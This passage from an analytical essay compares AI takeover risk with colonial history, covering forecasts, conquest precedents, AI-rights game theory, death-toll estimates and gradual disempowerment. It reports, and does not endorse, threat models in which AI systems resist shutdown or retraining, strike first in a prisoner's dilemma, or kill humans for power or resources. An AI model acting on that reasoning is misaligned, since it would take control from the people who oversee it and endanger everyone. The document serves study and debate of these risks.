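The second row is the 22% for any takeover minus the first row. It is approximate because the deaths had to come within ten years of building powerful AI, while some of the takeovers could come later. Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future at 46%, the sum of all four rows. A question about most people dying would count only 20 of those 46 points. His 2023 view of AI risk could therefore be accurately reported as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question.

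### Forecasts from late 2026

Christiano has since become much more worried. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but hoped it was lower because governments might slow development down (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview with Patel published a week later, Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano also saw a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The 2023 figure of 22% had no such deadline.

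All of these forecasts are about control. Christiano told the Toronto audience that a takeover means AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, he said, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they did not.

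Journalists and readers easily turn such a statement into a forecast of deaths. Wells's article includes the line that AI "will probably kill most of us". In September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) put two different claims under one headline. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% risk of human extinction a reasonable estimate. Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and added that most people could die. It would be a mistake to average the two claims or to read either as an update of the tournament's 12% and 3%.

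### A record of outside rule

If deaths are the wrong measure, one could use the share of land or people that came under outside rule. The best-known figure, from Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, is that Europeans controlled 84% of the world's land by 1914, up from 35% in 1800.

The 84% includes Europe, which is 8% of the land, and former colonies such as the United States, but leaves out Antarctica. Without Europe, the share is about 83% for 1914 and 29% for 1800. The 84% figure goes back to an older book that gave no source, so Hoffman recalculated it and got between 83.0% and 84.4%. The recalculation for 1800 gave 36% to 51%, depending on how much of their claimed territory Europeans controlled, but Hoffman kept the lower published number.

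It is also unclear what should count as control. Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) quotes Hoffman as saying that only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had escaped European control by 1914, although Siam and Ethiopia were independent too. Turchin, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a review of Hoffman's book, argues that countries such as China were not truly independent either, given the Opium Wars, so on his view the true share is higher than 84%. Someone who gave weight to princes and emirs who still ran their own courts might choose a lower figure.

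Counting people instead of land makes a bigger difference. China alone had about a quarter of humanity in 1914. The European colonies in Asia and Africa had somewhat over 500 million of the world's roughly 1.8 billion people, so about 30% of humanity lived under colonial rule. The share of land is much higher because it includes Siberia, Canada, Australia and the Sahara, where few people lived, and because Europeans and their descendants were a large part of the world's population.

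Within single regions, losses of land and self-government often approached 100%. In Australia, every Aboriginal people came under British rule, and in the contiguous United States, tribes lost about 94% of their land. Using these losses to support pessimism about AI means extrapolating from regions to the whole world, and no newcomer has ever ruled all of humanity, just as no event has ever killed all of it. Anyone who rejects extrapolating from Mexico's death rate to the world's should have the same doubts about extrapolating from Australia's loss of self-government.

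The European powers were rival empires, not a single ruler, and they went to war with each other in 1914. The largest, the British Empire, held about a quarter of the world's land and people. The Black Death killed about 27% of humanity. The largest historical case is therefore roughly a quarter of the whole, whether measured by deaths or by control under a single ruler.

A record of lost control also needs to specify how long a loss must last to count. Colonial rule was close to its peak in 1914, and most colonies in Asia and Africa were independent within about 60 years. A forecaster interested in permanent loss would have to leave most of these colonies out, which would reduce the share of people counted far more than the share of land.

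Freitas-Groff's separate estimates for control of resources draw partly on governments and corporations, which hold between 5% and 50% of resources, depending on how one counts, and got most of them without wiping anyone out. This approach places the risk of existential catastrophe somewhere between these estimates and those for extinction, which seems the right way to use such a record. The extinction estimates omit permanent disempowerment, while the resource estimates include outcomes in which AI systems hold a great deal and leave humans better off.

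### In defence of counting deaths

Death fractions are hard to replace when the question is about deaths. A health ministry planning for a pandemic, for example, needs to know how often pandemics have killed 1% of humanity. It is also easier to agree on what counts as a death than on what counts as control. Estimates of the deaths in Bengal in 1770 differ by a factor of ten, but historians agree on what they are trying to count, whereas Hoffman and Turchin disagree about whether China was independent.

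This is a good reason for the organisers of a forecasting tournament to prefer questions about deaths, though not a decisive one. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, so they did not have to wait for the outcome. They could have scored a question about disempowerment in the same way, provided they defined it clearly enough that participants had the same outcome in mind.

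Using death fractions as evidence about catastrophe in general is a mistake. If catastrophe means mass death or permanent loss of control, the chance of mass death is only a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe. A superforecaster who gives mass death a 2% chance could consistently give catastrophe in this wider sense a 3% or a 40% chance.

How much a low forecast of deaths should reassure us depends on how we think AI systems would gain control. Someone who thinks they could gain it only by killing a large part of humanity can reasonably treat a low forecast as evidence against takeover. The same forecast is much weaker evidence for someone who expects them to gain power mainly through alliances, debts and paid services, as the East India Company began to do in Bengal.

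## Why conquered peoples survived, and whether AI would spare humans for the same reasons

Writers on AI have used other small groups of conquerors as precedents besides the East India Company. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, chose three. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell within two and a half years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the main ports of the Indian Ocean, for Portugal between 1510 and 1515.

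### The conquistadors, disease and local allies

Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue against the view that an AI system could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined. The conquistadors appeared far weaker than the empires they faced, knew little about them and spent part of their time fighting each other. They had better technology, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico. The Spanish and Portuguese also had diplomatic and strategic skill from earlier conquests, such as that of the Canary Islands. If these advantages were enough, an AI system might need only a moderate lead in technology and cunning to take over.

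Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason Europeans were able to conquer the Americas. They did so centuries before they conquered most of Africa, where people had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried. Kokotajlo replied that even after losing 90% of their people, the Aztecs and Incas would still have vastly outnumbered their attackers. Barnett thought this far too simple, since a state that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command.

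The timing in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's claim. Cortés had already allied with Tlaxcala, an enemy of Tenochtitlan, and taken the emperor Moctezuma prisoner before smallpox arrived in 1520. In Peru, an epidemic probably came first and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, but he took ports, where good ships were a great advantage, not whole empires. Kokotajlo limited the claim to periods of chaos for a time, then dropped the limit after reading several histories.

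The local allies matter more for the question of survival. Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous warriors. The Spanish needed these allies, which gave them a reason to keep some people content. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* notes that the Tlaxcalans won exemptions from tribute, the right to bear arms and somewhat better jobs under Spanish rule. All three conquerors wanted living subjects or trading partners. Their conquests are good evidence that a small group can take power, but much weaker evidence about whether the conquered would survive a conqueror who had no use for them.

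### Lists of precedents

An essay from January 2026, written with extensive help from AI, lists precedents for thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong. Its cases of takeover include British Australia, the conquistadors, the Norman conquest of England, the Manchu conquest of China and the East India Company. Because the author chose cases in which the stronger party won and did harm, the cases can show that such outcomes happen but not how often.

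The cases also ended very differently. Twenty years after the Battle of Hastings in 1066, English landholders had only about 5% of the land in England, but the English survived and the Normans' descendants ended up speaking their language. The Manchus conquered China in wars that killed millions and ruled it for more than two and a half centuries, but most Manchus came to speak Chinese. Aboriginal Tasmanians, by contrast, came close to dying out.

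Another writer uses examples from nature to reach the opposite conclusion, that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves hunt rodents rather than the young monkeys. Swimmers avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. On this view, greater capability would make it easier for an AI system to destroy humans, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so catastrophe would not necessarily become more common.

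This argument counts many pairs of species that do not need the same things. Humans coexist with plankton because people have little other use for most of the ocean. Any count of present-day relationships also leaves out the species that humans have already wiped out. Even if every option gets cheaper, a different one can become the cheapest. For example, farmers who could pollinate their crops by machine for almost nothing would have less reason to look after bees.

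### Seven reasons for survival

It is more useful to ask why conquered peoples survived when they did, and whether the same causes would operate again. The blogger Scott Alexander asked in 2023 why Americans had left Native Americans any land or rights at all, and suggested three reasons:

- Moral restraint: enough Americans came to think that finishing them off would be wrong.
- The cost of finishing the conflict: Native Americans could do more damage than their remaining land was worth.
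- Coalitions: other minorities defended Native rights because a government that could strip one group of its rights could do the same to them.

Conquered peoples probably also survived because newcomers wanted labour and taxes, the newcomers' empires competed with each other, newcomers usually spread slowly, and they needed the same air, food and climate as the people they conquered.

Alexander imagines a future where humans are in roughly the position of Native Americans today, poor and with little influence but protected by the same laws as everyone else. Kokotajlo, whom he consulted, gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

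### Labour, land and California

The conquerors' need for labour and taxes probably protected the most people, because the largest conquered populations, such as those of India and Java, worked for them or paid them taxes. This need protected people much less where they were easy to replace. For long periods, planters in Britain's Caribbean colonies found it cheaper to buy new enslaved workers than to keep alive the ones they had. Traders landed more than two million enslaved Africans in these colonies, but only about 670,000 enslaved people were alive there at emancipation in 1834.

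Where newcomers wanted land, this protection could disappear. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the historian Patrick Wolfe describes a "logic of elimination" in settler colonies. Settlers needed to end the earlier inhabitants' ownership of the land, and killing was only one way to do that. They could also deport people, break up shared land into private plots, or take children away and raise them outside their own culture.

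Wolfe uses American racial categories to illustrate the difference between wanting a people's land and wanting their labour. Americans usually counted a child with one enslaved Black ancestor as Black, which gave slave owners more workers, but they often counted an Indian child with one white ancestor as less Indian, which left fewer people with a claim to land. Tasmania's officials reasoned about "half-castes" as Americans did about Indians. By this logic, a settler colony always tends to eliminate a people as a landholding society, though not always by mass murder.

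In California, newcomers first wanted Native people's labour and later mostly wanted their land. Mexican ranchers had depended on Native workers, and in 1848, the first year of the gold rush, at least half the miners may have been Native. Then the non-Native population grew from about 14,000 to about 380,000 in twelve years. Employers could now find other workers, and white miners attacked Native miners, whom they saw as competitors. An 1850 law still let settlers force Native people to work, and kidnappers sold several thousand children into service.

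In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870. He documents about 9,500 to 16,000 killings from 1846 to 1873. That is 8–13% of the decline, although many killings must have left no record. Disease, hunger, forced labour and fewer births account for most of the rest, and settlers caused much of the hunger by taking the land that had fed Native people. Vigilantes did most of the killing, but the state also paid militias to hunt Native people, and Congress reimbursed it for much of the cost.

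When the need for their labour faded, the Native Californian population fell by about four fifths within a generation. Some survived, and California has more than 100 federally recognised tribes today, so something other than the value of their work must have protected the survivors.

### Could trade protect humans?

AI systems would value human labour only if it were worth more to them than any other use of the resources that keep people alive. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that human labour could meet that condition for a surprisingly long time, provided the law lets AI systems trade.

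Under present law, AI systems are property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and a system that can plan has good reason to prevent this. In one model of this conflict, each side can attack, by trying to disempower the other for good, or leave the other alone. The numbers in the model are illustrative.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
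|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI's payoffs are the same, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have had 3,000 each if both had kept the peace.

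Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People could then give an AI system computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer, for example. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. A right not to be switched off would do less good on its own, because it would burden humans without benefiting them, so an AI system would have little reason to trust them to keep honouring it.

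The result depends on how much each side cares about later deals. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would simply require more deals, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking yields more. For trade to be worth more than attacking, the discount has to be under 0.06% per deal. An AI system that expects its makers to replace it next year might discount the future much more heavily than that, unless the deals came very fast. Even where trade is worth more than war, a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first.

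Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it and using that time to earn $500. Similarly, an AI system that is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. If it is short of energy, however, people are using up what it needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do best to let "humans starve in the dark".

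Critics object that the theory of comparative advantage assumes peace. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory requires both trading partners to own themselves. If England had conquered Portugal instead of trading with it, the Portuguese might have made the same wine, but their welfare would have depended on the conqueror's wishes. *Comparative advantage and AI* adds that the stronger side may gain more from trade than from going separate ways, but still more from killing the other side and taking its goods. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, similarly argues that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land.

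Native Americans traded with Europeans on a large scale, and in the Hudson's Bay Company's territory this trade helped to protect them for as long as the newcomers wanted furs more than land. The company, which the English Crown chartered in 1670, needed Cree and other trappers to bring it furs and had little interest in farmland. For two centuries few settlers entered most of its territory. Canada took the territory over in 1870, and treaties, reserves and farmers soon followed.

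Humans who work for AI systems might also earn too little to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but does not guarantee a living wage. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. *The Intelligence Curse* makes a related comparison with resource-rich states, whose rulers get their income from natural resources rather than from taxing people's work, and so neglect their citizens.

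Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence that trade reduces violence. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded have less religious conflict today. But neither community could have easily destroyed or replaced the other. For AI systems that could defeat humans with almost no loss to themselves, Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make no difference: "We are dead either way." They propose rights for systems that are strong enough to threaten humanity but might still lose, but those rights could help such systems grow richer and stronger.

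### The cost of finishing a conflict

Small groups have sometimes survived because the last stage of a conquest was not worth the trouble. The United States fought three wars against the Seminole of Florida and deported most of them, but in 1858 it stopped pursuing the last few hundred, who had withdrawn into the southern swamps. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* says that Māori kept more land and legal standing than Aboriginal Australians partly because they had muskets, strong fortifications and leaders with whom the British could negotiate. It adds that resistance can provoke reprisals, as it did in Tasmania.

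This protects the weaker side only if it can do damage that is large compared with what can still be taken from it. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so there is room for a deal. If instead the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1%, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting and would accept no deal that left humans more than about 2%. As in the raid-or-trade model of the American frontier, the weaker side's share shrinks as its chance of winning falls.

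Two per cent of a very rich world might still keep everyone alive and comfortable. But the AI has a reason to leave humans that share only while they have some ability to fight back. Alexander expects human power to start high and then decline, as people hand over first the economy and then perhaps the military. The likely losses from a war might deter AI systems for some years, but not after that.

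People could try to make better use of those years. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and making credible contracts with them. A cautious system might prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world. Alexander describes a similar idea of rewarding misaligned systems that turn themselves in. Kokotajlo's main worry was whether humans would keep the bargain. That worry is reasonable, because governments in this history often broke their agreements once the other side was weak.

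### Rival empires and coalitions

For much of the eighteenth century the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, held a strong position between the French and British colonies, because each empire feared that they would join the other. They lost much of this advantage when France gave up Canada in 1763. Siam survived partly because it held a similar position between rival empires.

Rivalry between AI systems would protect humans only if humans could still affect who won. An AI system might want human allies early on, when people own the factories and command the armies, much as Cortés wanted the Tlaxcalans. Later, humans might have nothing to contribute. Several competing systems could also be more dangerous than one. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that having more rogue systems makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing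 a great many people, for instance with a pandemic.

Alexander's third reason, coalitions, requires members of the stronger group to fear that they could be next, so the number of AI factions matters. If every copy of one company's model has the same values, there may be only a handful of factions, and they could make treaties with each other without any general law that also covers humans. If AI systems differ a good deal, more of them might want laws that protect the weak.

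*Against Coercion* (2026) relies on this idea. It proposes a contract that gives AI systems legal personhood and ownership of their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and computing resources. A superintelligent system would have reason to keep to this contract because it protects AI systems from each other as well as from humans.

The strong can protect each other and leave everyone else out. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which no African ruler took part in, European governments agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid fighting each other over it. A coalition of AI systems would protect humans only if its members found it hard to write a rule that covered themselves and excluded humans. Such a rule would be easy to write because anyone could tell the two groups apart.

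### Time, air and food

Conquest often took generations, which could give native peoples time to adapt. Plains peoples had horses, and many had guns, long before settlers arrived in large numbers. Japan had heard about Western power from Dutch traders, who warned its government that an American fleet was coming in 1853. Slow expansion also gave the newcomers time to change their minds. Britain annexed New Zealand about fifty years after it began to settle Australia, and by then the treatment of Aboriginal people had become a scandal at home.

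This protection depends on how fast the stronger side grows compared with how fast the weaker side can adapt. Alexander thinks any comparable struggle between human and AI factions would fit into three or four years. A people that needed forty years to learn a rival's weapons, language and laws would have learned very little in that time. Humans might adapt faster with help from their own AI systems, but only if those systems were trustworthy.

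Settlers also had the same physical needs as the people they displaced. They ruined hunting grounds, but they would not knowingly have made a whole country too hot to live in or taken the oxygen out of its air. Land that didn't suit them became a refuge. The Inuit kept most of the Arctic to themselves for centuries largely because few Europeans wanted to live there, and malaria kept European settlers out of much of tropical Africa.

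Conquered peoples survived partly because every conqueror in the record also needed a habitable planet. This reason was easy to overlook because it always held, and it is the one that most clearly fails to carry over to AI. AI systems would need energy, materials and a way to get rid of heat, but not crops, drinking water or breathable air. Even a desert that is useless to a farmer is a good place for solar panels.

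### Moral restraint

Moral restraint is the only one of these reasons that does not depend on humans being useful or dangerous. Its record is mixed. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas helped persuade the Spanish Crown to restrict forced labour in the Americas, though colonists resisted and many restrictions failed. In the 1830s British humanitarians pressed their government to protect Indigenous peoples, and their ideas influenced the Treaty of Waitangi. Both campaigns probably saved lives, but neither prevented Indigenous peoples from losing most of their land.

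After 1890 Native Americans had little military power left and their labour was worth little to the national economy, yet their population began to recover. This counts against the claim that survivors always lose their protection once they stop being useful. But other Americans could recognise them as fellow human beings, and many felt some shame about the past.

People who meant to be kind could also do things that the recipients hated. Many reformers who supported the Dawes Act called themselves friends of the Indian and sincerely believed that private plots and boarding schools would help. As a result, Native Americans lost most of their remaining land, and thousands of children were taken from their families. A stronger party may care about a people and still want them to become something else.

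Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect something much worse from AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers would by default lose control of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). A page on the book's website, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, gives the short answer "Not in the way that matters." It argues that a system can behave well 95% of the time without having values that are 95% good, and that many slightly human-like preferences do not involve keeping actual humans alive and well.

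An AI could kill humans without hating them. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* includes a parable in which a new superintelligence burns humans and the rest of the biosphere for energy to build galaxies full of puppet shows, which satisfy some odd drive it picked up in training. Humans die because they and their planet are made of useful material. *But why would the AI kill us?* responds to the objection that people still keep horses. It argues that people keep them because some people like horses, and that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system like humans in the right way.

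### How many people would survive a takeover?

Greenblatt, who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, thinks it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die in one. In 2025 he estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average and had about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He called these rough notes on a speculative subject. His estimate covers three causes of death:

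| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry destroys what people need to live | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, extinction included |
| AI systems want to kill people, or to alter them in ways that amount to killing | 4% | 8% chance of very many deaths, extinction included |
| AI systems kill people in order to gain or keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

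(The last row assumes that industry has not already caused extinction.)

Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that industrial expansion would kill everyone if AI systems had no motive to prevent it. But he thinks a tiny motive could be enough, because moving people into shelters while AI systems built up their industry would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. For a system that aimed to use other galaxies, that delay would mean losing well under a billionth of the resources it could ever have. Leaving the Earth intact would mean losing more, though probably still less than a billionth.

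He puts the chance that an AI system would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. The motive might come from slight kindness, or from trade with others who care about humans, such as aliens the AI system expects to meet. Because a small motive may not be enough, he puts the chance that one exists and keeps people alive through the expansion at about 70%.

One critic replied that an agent can care slightly about something and still devote no resources to it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI system might prefer a world with humans, all else equal, but give that up for one more galaxy of whatever it likes best. Greenblatt agreed that some motives work this way, but he expects a different kind, a willingness to make small sacrifices to respect the wishes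 of beings who already exist. He argues that most humans would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy.

Soares answered that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that it would probably like something else better than humans as they are now. The history of boarding schools gives this some support. Soares also thought the idea that AI systems would save humans to trade with aliens was too specific to deserve a high probability. That criticism is fair, and it matters because Greenblatt attributes about 60% of the motive for sparing humans to trade and 40% to kindness.

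Greenblatt and his critics also disagree about killing during the takeover. Greenblatt notes that human coups usually kill a small share of the population, often because avoiding bloodshed helps the plotters win. Critics reply that a general who seizes a country wants people to rule, whereas an AI system would not need them. Greenblatt answers that some dictators live off mineral revenue and need very few of their citizens. He accepts that weaker AI systems might kill more people than stronger ones, because they would have more to fear from survivors. The ability to fight back protected some conquered peoples, but it could therefore get more people killed in the early stages of an AI takeover.

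Powerful states have often tolerated small groups that they had no use for and could easily have destroyed, which is some evidence for Greenblatt's view that sparing humans would take few resources. But his estimate also depends heavily on whether AI systems would have even a slight wish to spare people, and we can't learn that from history. Greenblatt and Soares agree that humans would lose control. Greenblatt expects a takeover to disempower humanity whether or not it kills anyone, and Soares says that the survivors would at best live something like zoo animals.

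## Gradual loss of control to AI compared with the historical cases

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that steady improvements in AI could be enough for humans to lose control, even if no AI system seizes it and nobody plans the outcome. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without people, and that this reason will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

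### How institutions could stop needing people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without meaning to, because institutions need people to do their work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which Kulveit and colleagues see as a major reason why states built schools and extended the vote. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Harmful ideologies have also had a limit, since one that ruined its followers would eventually have none left.

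Competition would make it hard to keep people in these roles. A company whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI systems decide, and governments will worry about falling behind a rival's army or economy. Students will stop training for work they expect AI to do, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire. If voters chose to tax AI companies and share out the money, the government would be supporting its citizens instead of depending on their taxes, so it would have less to fear from ignoring them.

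This is close to the difference between a colony of rule and a settler colony. Kulveit and colleagues in effect expect people's relation to their own institutions to become less like the first and more like the second. The colonial record gives some support to the idea that being needed protects people, but it is weaker evidence that a society's own institutions would abandon people they no longer needed. Modern states spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. However, pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Nobody knows whether such spending would last in a country where hardly anyone worked.

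### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay comfortable or even grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though their society is rich overall.

Suppose people's spending starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while the spending that AI systems direct to their own operations starts at 5 and grows by 30% a year. The two are about equal after 13 years. After 30 years people spend 243, but that is less than 2% of the total, so they are better off but have almost no say in what the economy produces. If demand from AI operations has made land, food and energy five times as expensive, people can afford only about half as much of these as at the start, and their disempowerment is absolute as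 well as relative.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the Indigenous peoples of North America today. They write that these cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever. Artists blend traditional and contemporary methods, digital media spread cultural knowledge, and tribes have stronger ties with each other. Yet these cultures have little influence within modern states. Human culture might similarly thrive in a world where AI systems produce most culture and increasingly consume it.

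The example partly fits the present, but it leaves out the epidemics, the wars, the loss of most of their land and the removal of children to boarding schools that preceded these peoples' marginal position. "More vibrant than ever" is also hard to reconcile with the many languages that children no longer learn. The recovery of recent decades came largely after tribes regained some self-government, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss that would be effectively irreversible. The example therefore shows that a culture can flourish with little power, but not that losing power is usually so mild.

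### The steps compared

Several steps by which peoples lost control have counterparts in this scenario. Most of the last column is prediction.

| Step | Historical cases | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing newcomers in to gain on a rival | Mir Jafar used the East India Company's army against the nawab | Companies and governments adopt AI to keep up with competitors |
| Delegating revenue or administration | The Mughal emperor let the Company collect Bengal's taxes | AI companies supply much of the tax revenue, and AI systems draft laws and run services |
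| Depending on the newcomers' services | Nawabs relied on the Company's troops | Governments rely on AI for policing and defence |
| Losing the means to reverse course | Bengal's taxes paid for the Company's army, and Māori became a minority | Few people can still do the work, and strikes no longer hurt |

New Zealand's land court is arguably a closer parallel than Bengal, though Bengal is better known. In Bengal, the East India Company was a single organisation whose officials knew what they wanted, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe requires only that people and institutions follow their own incentives. A Māori owner who expected relatives to sell had a reason to sell first, and a company that expects its competitors to automate has a similar reason to automate first. This can happen even if most of those involved would prefer that nobody sold or automated.

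The early steps toward losing control can also raise people's incomes. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise while AI automates some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages then collapse shortly before AI automates the last tasks. Workers in that economy would have good evidence for years that automation was helping them, much as Māori who sold crops to the first settlers had good evidence that settlement was helping them.

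### Where the comparison fails

People build, own and train AI systems. No society in the historical record had this advantage over newcomers. Māori could bargain with settlers, but they could not decide whether settlers would want land. If developers can reliably give AI systems the aims they intend, the historical cases are much weaker evidence that people will lose control to AI.

Developers cannot currently do this reliably. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, wrote to the prime minister about the risks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the institute's directors as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The directors also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

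AI systems also have no homeland to return to. Britain could leave India, and most of its officials had somewhere else to go. Critics of colonial rule could also appeal to the British public, but people would have no such public to appeal to against AI systems. On the other hand, AI systems cannot get reinforcements from a homeland, and their data centres stand on land that governments control and run on electricity that people can still cut off.

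AI systems could grow in number much faster than settlers did, because they can be copied. New Zealand's settler population grew from about 2,000 in 1840 to 59,000 in 1858, doubling roughly every four years, and Māori could watch the ships arrive. A company can start thousands of copies of an AI model in a day if it has the chips, so the number of chips is a better guide to how fast such a population could grow than the history of migration. Unlike settlers, who disagreed with each other, copies of one model also tend to share the same flaws, so a mistake in its training would affect all of them.

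### Rule by AI and rule by its owners

The political scientist Allison Stanger also compares the present with the East India Company, but she criticises the people who run technology firms. In 2025, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she argued that these firms, and AI companies in particular, were repeating colonisation at a faster pace. She likened the Company's gradual takeover in India to the rapid spread of DOGE, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, through the American government. She expected private power to grow through algorithms that control information, critical infrastructure turned into a weapon, and cryptocurrencies that escape public accountability. She warned that without immediate intervention, democracies risk permanent subordination to "unelected digital sovereigns".

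In Stanger's scenario, most citizens have lost their self-government, but humans are still in charge of the AI systems. They might not stay in charge. The East India Company's directors in London often failed to control their own officials in Bengal, who made private fortunes against the Company's interest, and an AI company's directors could lose control of their systems in a similar way. Parliament increasingly supervised the Company from 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, but these reforms only changed which British institution ruled India and did not return power to Indians. Keeping AI under human control might likewise not comfort citizens who have lost their self-government.

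The remedies differ too. Better training methods could stop AI systems from pursuing aims of their own, but the same methods would make them more obedient to a small group of owners. Competition law, public access to information and limits on private power address rule by owners but would do little against a system that nobody could control.

A recent dispute in Britain involves the kind of power Stanger describes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused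 on the company's behalf, saying the information could help other developers move faster, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the refusal added to concerns that AI companies put competition above public safety. A private company was able to withhold evidence from an elected body without any AI system having goals of its own.

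### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest study of disempowerment in actual AI use covers individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic at the time, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Transcripts rarely show whether this has happened, so the study mainly measures the potential for it. An AI model rated each conversation's risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions on a scale from none to severe. For example, a severe risk to beliefs could mean that Claude confirmed a user's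 delusion about a government plot. A severe risk to actions meant that the user handed over many decisions across different parts of life.

| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
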